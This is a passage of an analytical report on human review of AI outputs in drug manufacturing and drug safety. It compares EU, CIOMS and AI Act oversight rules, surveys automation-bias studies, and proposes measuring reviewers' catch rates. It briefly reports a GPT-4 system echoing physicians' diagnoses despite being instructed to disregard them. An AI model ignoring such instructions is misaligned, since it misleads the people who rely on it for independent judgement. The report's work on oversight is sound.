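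CIOMS adds a third arrangement, human-in-command, to oversight in the loop and on the loop. In this arrangement, people decide whether, when and how to use an AI system. One system can involve all three. For example, managers decide to build a tool that extracts data from side-effect reports, specialists help develop its reference data and later run quality checks, and a case handler confirms the extracted data before the case moves on.

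The report's default is stricter than the draft annex's. Under it, some human oversight is always necessary, and a company with no human in the loop or on the loop in any major or supporting process should justify this with a risk assessment and have other safeguards in place. A person should have full control of the final output if the model cannot match established human performance, the case is complex or ambiguous, or the risk is unacceptably high.

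The amount of oversight also depends on how much harm an undetected mistake could do. CIOMS contrasts a tool that looks for duplicate reports in a very large database with one that looks for new safety problems. The duplicate finder will miss some pairs, with little or no effect on patients. With the safety tool, late detection of a serious problem in a widely used medicine would be very rare but could be disastrous.

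Once a tool is proven, the CIOMS report allows companies to check its outputs less often, use smaller samples or examine each output in less depth. Companies should define in advance what performance would justify reducing the checks. After any change to the system, checks should focus on the outputs that the change affects. The report also allows a second, independent model to help with monitoring.

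The report does not exclude language models, and one of its worked examples uses them to extract data from side-effect cases. It calls for extra caution, because a reviewer can mistake fluent, invented text for fact, and it acknowledges that human review alone does not guarantee accurate outputs. The process must remain reliable even when the model is wrong. A company could hardly meet that condition with a single reviewer and no other safeguard.

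So CIOMS would accept, with precautions, a kind of model that the draft annex excludes from critical manufacturing. The difference is partly justified, because an extraction error usually affects one case, whereas a wrong limit in a specification applies to every batch tested against it. But an error in a single case can also hide a serious reaction, so companies that want to use generative AI in manufacturing can reasonably ask why careful review should count for so much less there.

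### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's own rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 binds the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26 binds the deployer, which uses the system. A drug company that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

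Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Some safeguards belong in the system, and the provider may identify others for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically (text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). Other provisions require that they be able to override the output or stop the system.

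Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it operates. Neither article contains a general duty to review every output. The Act's closest rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

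The Act's reference to automation bias is unusual because it makes a concept from psychology part of a legal duty. In the abstract of the journal version of *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point to an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers and to the difficulty of enforcing a duty about awareness. They also find that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a drug company, the context would include how many outputs a reviewer has to approve in a day, which the company decides and the software vendor may never know.

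Awareness is also a low standard, since a reviewer can know all about automation bias and still approve a wrong rating. Clause 3.3 of the draft annex is more useful because it would have the company monitor how the operator performs.

No company has to comply with either article yet. The postponement to December 2027 and August 2028 took effect less than a week before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply, according to the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

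### Three uses under the three texts

Drafting specifications with a generative model is the hardest use to classify. The limits in a specification determine which batches pass, and the approved text may be the model's draft word for word, so on a cautious reading the use is critical and the draft annex would rule it out. A company could argue that drafting is non-critical because only the approved document affects the product. FDA's letter to Purolea allowed for AI-drafted specifications as long as the quality unit reviewed and cleared them. Until the final annex settles the matter, a company that supplies both markets could have a drafting process that satisfies FDA but fails in the EU.

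The table shows what each text would require of people in three uses. The entries are interpretations, and those for Annex 22 refer to the July 2025 draft.

| Use | Draft Annex 22 | CIOMS report | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet inspection by a static image model | After full testing, no check of each tablet. Experts set the criteria, review the features and monitor performance, and a person would normally decide "undecided" tablets. After reduced testing, a monitored operator keeps records and may have to check every output. | Does not apply | Normally no duty, because the use falls outside the high-risk category |
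| Side-effect case intake by a language model | Does not apply | Extensive checks at first, then fewer as evidence of good performance builds up. A person keeps control of complex or ambiguous cases. | Usually no duty, but the company should assess each system. A high-risk system would need competent overseers who can override it. |
| Specifications drafted by a generative model | If critical, the company should not use the model, even with a reviewer. If non-critical, qualified staff are responsible for making sure that the outputs are suitable. | Does not apply | Normally no duty, because the use falls outside the high-risk category |

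## How reviewers become rubber stamps

The rules on oversight all depend on reviewers noticing when the AI is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says the assumption that people will review AI content effectively and consistently is not always true. A rubber stamp is a reviewer who approves nearly everything without a check that could have led to rejection. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is a rubber stamp, because most of a good tool's outputs should be approved, so the test is how the reviewer handles the few that are wrong.

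Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. It is the over-reliance on automation that the AI Act warns overseers about. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a quality reviewer accepts a "low" rating for a serious deviation. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem that the tool did not flag, as when an AI-drafted procedure leaves out a cleaning step and the reviewer doesn't notice. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide limited attention. A reviewer with several duties will pay least attention to the one that the tool seems to be handling.

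### A tool that is usually right

Checking takes time, and when a tool is nearly always right, the checks almost never find anything. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, Andy Greenberg of the consultancy Eliquent Life Sciences says complacency is a predictable response. After enough correct answers, people put less effort into checking the next one. This is his opinion, but experiments with doctors suggest the same thing.

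In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience. The experiment had no unaided group for comparison. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing.

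*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

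The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three was about twice as large. The trial had no group that worked without AI. The control group had correct advice for every case, so part of the gap could come from the other physicians lacking that help in three cases, rather than from the errors misleading them.

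### Rare errors

The physicians in the Pakistani trial who received flawed advice encountered errors in half their cases. A tool that a drug company would want to keep is wrong far less often. Greenberg's colleague Brice Dreamer told O'Connell that a platform that works 99% of the time can be even more of a problem in the other 1%, because its users have come to trust it too much. A reviewer who approves 20 outputs a week from such a tool would encounter about one error every five weeks.

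Rare errors are harder to find, even without an AI's suggestion. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Reading a deviation report is a different task, but it also requires someone to keep looking for something that usually isn't there.

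Reviewers also learn from what happens after they object. Suppose a classifier rates 1,000 deviations and gets 10 wrong, and a reviewer who judges each deviation independently gets 5% wrong. The reviewer would dispute about 50 of the correct ratings and nine or ten of the wrong ones. Colleagues who looked into these disputes would side with the classifier about five times out of six. After a few months, a sensible reviewer would object less often and would miss some errors they would previously have disputed.

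A manager may have trouble telling when reviewers have become rubber stamps. Dreamer advises site leaders to pay attention if the correction rate drops to zero or review times suddenly shorten. Either change could mean that the tool has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

### Time pressure and volume

Time pressure appears to make errors from deferring to AI larger but not more frequent, at least in one pathology study. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with it. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The latter made up about 7% of all assessments, and the rate was the same with and without time pressure.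 Under pressure, however, the experts who gave way to the AI ended up further from the true value.

These results are only descriptive, because filtering left too little data for the usual statistical tests. The 7% also understates how easily the experts gave way to the AI's errors, since the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments.

Unlike participants in a short experiment, reviewers in a drug company face a new queue every day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and stop to ask for permission. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. This is a position paper with no experiment on volume, but the same thing could easily happen in side-effect monitoring. A case handler who must confirm 60 AI-coded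 reports in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, and some reports come with a long hospital letter.

Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when time is short, the task is demanding, and the system seems authoritative. Gitau expects hospital staff to see any validated system as authoritative. A drug company's validation report could likewise make a tool seem authoritative to the company's reviewers, although the report is meant to show them how far they can trust the tool.

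### Text that looks finished

When conventional software fails, the user often sees an alarm, an empty field or an interrupted process. Dreamer told O'Connell that an AI-written document, by contrast, can be complete and convincing but wrong where it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

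Citations can have a large effect on whether reviewers accept a wrong AI answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians were given 16 dermatology questions each. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23.

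The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so a physician who already found the AI persuasive may have read its sources more generously. Even so, the result should concern any company that asks its drafting tool to cite approved documents. A reviewer may open the reference, see the right limit for the right test, and not notice that it belongs to another strength of the product.

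According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact line of a batch record makes checking easy, but a paragraph on why a deviation is minor mostly gives the reviewer more text to check.

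### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the deviation tool described by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, a proposed rating was already in place when the quality team looked at the event.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after writing their own. Physicians who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

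Physicians who stayed close to the AI's answer usually benefited, because the AI alone averaged 87% and the researchers planted no errors. The trial can't show what happens when the first answer physicians see is wrong, so it doesn't settle the worry about anchoring.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect reviewers either. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all recorded their own answer first, but they still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 decisions where the AI was wrong.

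Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it was given the physician's answer, even though it had been instructed to disregard that answer. Similarly, if the person who reports a deviation calls it minor, a language model in a deviation tool may repeat that opinion, and the reviewer may mistake it for independent confirmation.

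### Missing expertise and missing sources

A reviewer has to know enough to recognise an error. In Dratsch's experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of images correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and even very experienced ones only 46%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals whose accuracy fell below its baseline when the AI's recommendation was wrong. It also notes that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

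That last finding matters in drug companies because a company can unintentionally make an output impossible to check. Suppose a model codes a side-effect report as non-serious nausea, and the reviewer's screen shows only the coded fields. If the original letter mentioned a night in hospital, which would make the case serious, even a careful reviewer could not find the error. Staff who used to read the whole letter may now read a summary by the same model that did the coding. If the model missed the hospital stay, the summary will probably omit it too.

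Reviewers need both expertise and access to sources. Purolea's owner could have read the regulations but did not know what to look for. Bhandari's quality team presumably knew a great deal about deviations but not about the gap in the model's training data.

### Little power to reject

Reviewers who cannot realistically reject an output have little reason to look for faults in it. Approval may take one click, while rejection may require a written justification, a new draft and a conversation with the production manager who is waiting for the document. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention, confidence and responsibility in ways that shape the judgement.

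The trials with physicians do not test this condition, because their participants could overrule the AI without consequences for themselves and no batch shipment depended on their decisions. The best evidence from the industry is FDA's finding about the weak quality unit at K.C. Pharmaceuticals, which did not involve AI. If a company like that gave its quality unit AI drafts to review, the unit would have more to approve without gaining any authority to refuse.

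### Loss of skill

In 1983 Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

The best-known test with AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, in a study summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

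Six points is a large drop in three months, and it may have other explanations. The patients in the two periods differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) was one of the letters readers wrote about the study. In reply to these letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work hypothesis-generating.

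One of those co-authors, Yuichi Mori, also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Given the margin of error, a drop as steep as the Polish one looks unlikely for this group, but a smaller one is possible. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the AI, compared with 31.9% without it, but kept no significant gain afterwards.

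Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution lets the underlying ability lapse. In a drug company, that ability is knowing what a sound procedure or a correct deviation rating looks like, and people largely acquire it by writing procedures and rating deviations themselves. Most of today's reviewers learned this before they had AI tools, but their successors may not. The colonoscopy studies cannot show how much that difference matters, because all the doctors in them had learned the procedure without AI.

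### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers miss errors and sometimes overrule correct outputs, so adding one does not necessarily improve on the AI alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies, Vaccaro and colleagues compared combinations of people and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the combinations did worse on average, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. They lost performance where the AI was better than the people, and gained where it was not. One likely reason for the losses is that people who perform worse than the AI overrule it when it is right.

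Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The comparison doesn't support that, because a human working with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the people who did the work before.

Later trials in medicine suggest that this is common. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 75% with conventional resources and did clearly better with AI, but no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, reviews this research and reports that doctors with a language model outperform unaided doctors on average on several diagnostic measures, but the size of the gain varies and the studies have a substantial risk of bias. Breast screening offers stronger evidence of a benefit. Sánchez describes a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000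 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not test the AI without radiologists.

Overall accuracy is also an incomplete measure for a drug company because it counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly raises a deviation from low to high causes an unnecessary investigation, while one who leaves a serious deviation at low may let a faulty batch reach patients. A reviewer could therefore lower the overall accuracy of a deviation classifier and still be worth having if the remaining mistakes were mostly harmless.

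### From clinicians to quality and drug-safety staff

None of these experiments tested quality or drug-safety staff, so applying their results to drug companies takes some judgement. Rating deviations is probably the closest match. Like diagnosis, it means reading an account of what happened and choosing a category, often with a plausible suggestion already on the screen. Coding side-effect reports is similar, and some of the people who do it have clinical training.

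Most of the experiments used wrong answers, so they apply less directly to reviewing an AI-drafted procedure, where the main danger may be a missing requirement. The nearest evidence again comes from mammography, where Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. But a radiologist can search the whole image, whereas someone reviewing a procedure has nothing on the page to show where a step is missing.

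Working conditions also differ, sometimes in drug companies' favour. A quality reviewer can often consult approved sources, telephone the site and finish the next day, and a second department may review the same document. The reviewer is worse off in other ways, because errors are rarer, the work goes on for years, and a rejection can hold up production.

The clinical results therefore probably show the direction of the effect, but they don't reliably show its size. A company can't assume that its own deviation team would have the 14-point loss found in Pakistan. The studies also don't show how a reviewer performs after a year with a tool that is wrong once in a hundred outputs, which is the situation most companies should expect. To find that out, a company would have to test its own reviewers with known errors.

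### The charge of "humanwashing"

Some critics think that oversight rules themselves do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Wilson and colleagues quote passages in which he wrote that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" and help agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. On this view, a weak reviewer can be worse than none, because the promise of review helps a bad tool gain acceptance.

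Wilson and colleagues call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They say the law can encourage it, because certain rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can escape the corresponding duties by adding a person. The draft Annex 22 would create a similar incentive in manufacturing by making qualified staff the main condition for using generative AI in non-critical work. A company that wants to use such a tool has a strong reason to appoint a reviewer but much less reason to check whether the reviewer catches errors.

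Green's point about responsibility applies less directly to drug companies. A government agency might blame the official who approved an algorithm's decision, but a US drug manufacturer's quality unit remains responsible no matter who reviewed the output. His point about legitimacy applies fully, because companies commonly answer regulators' concerns about AI by citing human review.

The main reply to the critics is that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and what reviewers are accountable for. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* seldom abandoned a correct judgement, while Dratsch's radiologists misjudged most of the images that came with a false suggestion. However, the two studies measured different things. The interface made a difference in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians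 with training in AI. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each recommendation, derived from three language models, and scored 7.6 points higher.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), the best-known experiment on accountability, found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Signing makes a reviewer formally answerable for accuracy, but if the company tracks only how quickly reviewers clear their queue, in practice they answer for speed.

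The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks oversight can never work, but Wilson and colleagues accept that people and machines can complement each other. They ask for evidence that the person affects the decision. The variation between studies makes that request harder to refuse, because a company cannot rely on evidence from a hospital, or even from another of its own sites where the tool, staff and workload are different.

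## Measuring and designing review that catches errors

A company can measure its own review instead of relying on results from hospitals. It needs to know how often the model is wrong and what share of the wrong outputs its reviewers detect, which is the catch rate. The two figures give the residual error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still pass review:

residual error rate = model error rate × (1 − catch rate)

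In an invented example, a model produces 10,000 outputs a year, and 2%, or 200, are wrong. Reviewers with a catch rate of 70% stop 140 errors and let 60 through, so the residual error rate is 0.6%. The vendor then improves the model until only 0.5%, or 50, are wrong. The reviewers now find so few errors that they check less carefully, and their catch rate falls to 20%. They stop 10 errors and let 40 through.

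Fewer errors get through than before, mainly because the model improved. Even without review, the new model would have let through 50 errors, compared with the 60 that passed review with the old one. If the reviewers had kept their old catch rate, only 15 would have passed. Review also now takes much more time for each error it catches. At five minutes per output, it takes about 830 hours a year, or six hours per error caught with the old model and 83 hours with the new one.

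The formula does not count the errors reviewers add by changing correct outputs. If they wrongly change one correct output in 200, they add about 50 errors a year with either model. They would still remove far more errors than that with the old model, but only 10 with the new one. The company would therefore be better off using the new model without review, unless the added errors were much less serious than those removed. A company should count the errors reviewers add as well as those they catch, and keep a separate count of the errors that could harm patients.

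### Adding a second reviewer

If a second reviewer also catches 70% of errors, and the two reviewers miss errors independently, only 18 of the 60 remaining errors get through. In practice, two reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose that 150 of the 200 errors are easy to see and 50 are subtle, and that each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The first reviewer still catches 70% of the errors, or 140, leaving 15 easy ones and 45 subtle ones. The second reviewer catches about 18 of those and misses 42, almost all of them subtle. Two colleagues who trained together and read the same AI summary could easily miss the same kinds of errors in this way. The second may also check less carefully after seeing the first one's signature.

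A second check adds more when it fails in different ways from the first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 15 of 95 cancers were each missed by at least one human first reader, and the AI missed eight. Four of the 15 appeared as asymmetries or areas of increased density, and the AI missed no cancers of that kind. These numbers are very small, but a drug company can apply the same idea cheaply. A simple program that compares every limit in an AI-drafted specification with the approved limits would find wrong numbers that two tired readers had missed.

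### How companies qualify visual inspectors

The drug industry already tests whether people can find rare faults. Manufacturers must inspect every container of an injectable drug for visible particles such as glass or fibres, using machines, trained people or both. FDA's draft guidance *Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021) calls detection "a probabilistic process" that depends on the product and on the particle's size and shape. FDA therefore expects companies to find out which particles trained people can reliably see.

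Inspectors qualify by examining a test set that mixes good units with units containing known defects. Usually no more than 10–20% of the units are defective, and the inspectors don't know which. The quality unit controls the sets so that nobody can manipulate the test. When a new kind of particle appears in production, the company adds an example to its training library. FDA's website lists the guidance as a draft that is not for implementation and contains only non-binding recommendations.

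Industry advice is more specific. *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products* (Shabushnig, 2022) describes a typical test set of 300 to 500 units with 30 to 50 defects. New inspectors should pass three times in a row at their normal working speed, wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of the good units. They should requalify at least once a year, and preferably also after several months away from the work. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use*, an industry guide by Posset, Krumbein and colleagues (2025), recommends requiring new inspectors to find every critical defect, meaning one that makes a product unfit for use.

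A single pass mark for a whole test set can be misleading. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* describes a hospital test in which operators passed if they judged at least 33 of 41 vials correctly. Thirty-four of the vials represented defects seen in production. If all 34 were defective, someone who rejected every vial would have passed. In a set with 10% defects, a reviewer who approves everything scores 90%. Companies need separate pass marks for defects found and good units accepted.

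A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that a reviewer catches nearly all errors. If a reviewer finds all 10 critical errors in a test, we can be 95% confident only that their catch rate is above about 74%. Finding all 30 errors across three such tests, each with different errors, would raise that lower bound to about 90%.

Experts disagree about whether a test can reproduce fatigue. Shabushnig recommends testing at the end of a shift, and ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* lists fatigue among the worst-case conditions that companies should consider under the EU's rules on sterile products. Posset and colleagues doubt that end-of-shift testing works, because people whose jobs depend on the result are nervous, and adrenaline counteracts tiredness. The same objection applies to any announced test of people who review AI outputs. Such a test measures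 how well they perform when they are trying hard, which may be much better than how they perform in routine work.

A company could qualify its deviation reviewers by testing them on old deviations, some with a wrong AI risk rating. This test would be harder to build than a set of vials, because whoever puts a glass chip in a vial knows it is there, while experts may disagree about whether a deviation is high-risk. Several experts should therefore agree on the correct rating before the company adds a deviation to the test. Reviewers also remember texts better than vials, so the company needs new test items every year.

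Making a good test set takes some effort even for vials. In *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel*, van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) surveyed five Dutch hospital pharmacies and found that their tests varied considerably. Commercial sets were expensive and could lack the usual defects, while collecting enough kinds of defect from production rejects might take a long time. The team made its own sets with chipped glass, pieces of rubber stopper and stray fibres, and numbered the vials in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Companies face a similar choice between past AI errors, which are realistic but scarce, and invented ones, which are plentiful but may be too obvious.

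### Planting errors in routine work

Test sets also contain far more errors than reviewers normally meet. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the session. Reviewers' catch rate in a qualification test is therefore likely to be higher than in their routine work.

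A company can get a more realistic figure by planting errors in the reviewers' ordinary queue. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. If they catch 14 of 20, the estimate is the same, but the interval is about 48% to 85%, which is too wide to be very useful. Few companies could plant 100 errors for each reviewer, so most would have to measure the team as a whole and use qualification tests for individuals.

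Planting needs controls, because a false entry in a GMP record is a serious problem. The system should withdraw each planted output before an approval takes effect, and someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted errors. A planted side-effect report must never reach the safety database. Reviewers should know that planting happens, but not when. Adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 outputs increases the work by only 1%. But with the improved model in the example, it triples the number of errors from 50 to 150, which may make reviewers slightly more alert.

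Planting known errors may not make reviewers better at catching them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports two laboratory experiments that mixed known cases, called catch trials, in with the rest. Compared with double screening, catch trials changed how readily people reported a tumour in the first experiment, but neither experiment produced convincing evidence that they made people better at telling tumours from normal tissue. Since the comparison was with two readers, planting could still help someone who works alone. A company should plant errors mainly to measure its review and should not expect planting alone to improve it much.

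### Sampling approved outputs

A company can directly estimate the rate of errors that remain after review by rechecking a random sample of approved outputs. Makers of injectables do this after inspecting every item in a batch, when the quality unit has a sample of the accepted items inspected again. They can then state with 95% confidence that no more than a certain percentage of the batch is defective, which is the form of statement FDA gives as an example.

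If 300 sampled approvals contain no errors, that percentage is about 1%, so up to 100 errors could have passed among 10,000 outputs. The company in the first example, which lets 60 errors through, would get a clean sample of 300 about one time in six. Lowering the percentage to 0.1% would take about 3,000 sampled approvals with no errors. A clean sample also doesn't show that the reviewers caught any errors, since the model may have made very few.

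These figures hold only if whoever checks the sample finds every error. If the checkers catch 70% of errors, the 1% limit rises to about 1.4%. They should therefore work from the original records, without seeing the AI's answer, and take longer than the first reviewer did.

Companies should set stricter limits for more serious errors, as makers of injectables do. The acceptable quality limit is roughly the worst average defect rate that a sampling plan tolerates. Shabushnig gives industry averages for this limit of 0.065% for critical defects, 0.65% for major ones and 2.5% for minor ones. One critical defect in the sample normally requires an investigation and a new inspection. A company could likewise review all recent deviation ratings again if its sample contained a single serious deviation rated low.

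### Errors that appear only in the aggregate

A company also has to compare outputs with each other because, as Bhandari points out in Pharmaceutical Online, a reviewer looks at one output at a time and some errors show up only across a few hundred. In Bhandari's packaging case, a single low rating for a packaging deviation looked unremarkable, so the client found the fault only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

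The reviewers might have caught some of the wrong ratings by reading more carefully and rating each event from the original records. But they could not have learned from any single record that the model had been developed without data from a packaging site. A second reviewer with the same screen could not have learned this either, nor could someone testing the team with planted errors from the sterile site alone.

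Trends in risk ratings take time to become clear. Suppose 10% of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk. A site with 20 deviations would have no high-risk ones about one time in eight, so their absence would mean little. With 60 deviations the chance falls to about one in 550, so someone should investigate if none are high-risk. The cause may be innocent, since packaging may be less risky than sterile filling. A small site might also need a year or more to collect 60 deviations, and any wrong ratings would stand during that time.

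It would have been quicker to test the classifier on packaging data before the site started using it. The draft Annex 22 from PIC/S calls for companies to divide expected inputs into relevant subgroups, such as geographical site. FDA's draft on visual inspection warns that an inspection procedure carried over from another site may not suit a new product.

### What reviewers see, and when

The evidence for the main design measures comes from medicine, visual inspection and practitioners' opinions, and some of it is limited.

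A common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The trials with doctors described earlier offer little evidence that this protects against wrong answers, because many doctors who judged first still gave up a correct answer. But it keeps reviewers in practice and records how often they abandon their own view, and whether they were right to. It also provides the measurement of human performance that a company needs before it can show that a model is at least as good. However, the reviewer has to do the whole job without help. A company could require this for a random tenth of the ratings, but it hardly suits drafting, where judging first would mean writing the document.

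The case for giving reviewers the original sources is stronger, since nobody can find a mismatch with a record they cannot see. In BioPharm International's *GxP Inspection-Ready AI Tools* (2026), quality executive James Meckstroth says the procedure should specify which source evidence a reviewer must check. For citations, consultant Brice Dreamer gave O'Connell three questions: does the reference exist, does it support the statement, and does the requirement apply to this product and process? The third takes the most expertise, and a reviewer in a hurry is likely to stop after the first. Source checks take time, so if a company adds them without reducing the number of outputs per reviewer, reviewers will probably mark the checks as done without doing them properly.

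### Workload and routing

For visual inspection, Posset and colleagues give a good-practice goal of 30 minutes' work followed by a break of at least five minutes, for no more than four hours in total. Reading deviation reports tires people differently, so a company shouldn't copy these numbers, but it could use the method in FDA's draft, which is to study how long each unit takes and when fatigue sets in. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, a reviewer who spends four hours a day checking can review 20 outputs. At that rate, a company with 10,000 outputs a year would need more than two full-time reviewers, which may cancel out much of the saving from the AI.

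Routing is meant to use that time better by sending people only the outputs with the lowest model confidence. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops recorded what people thought of these approaches, but not how many errors each one caught.

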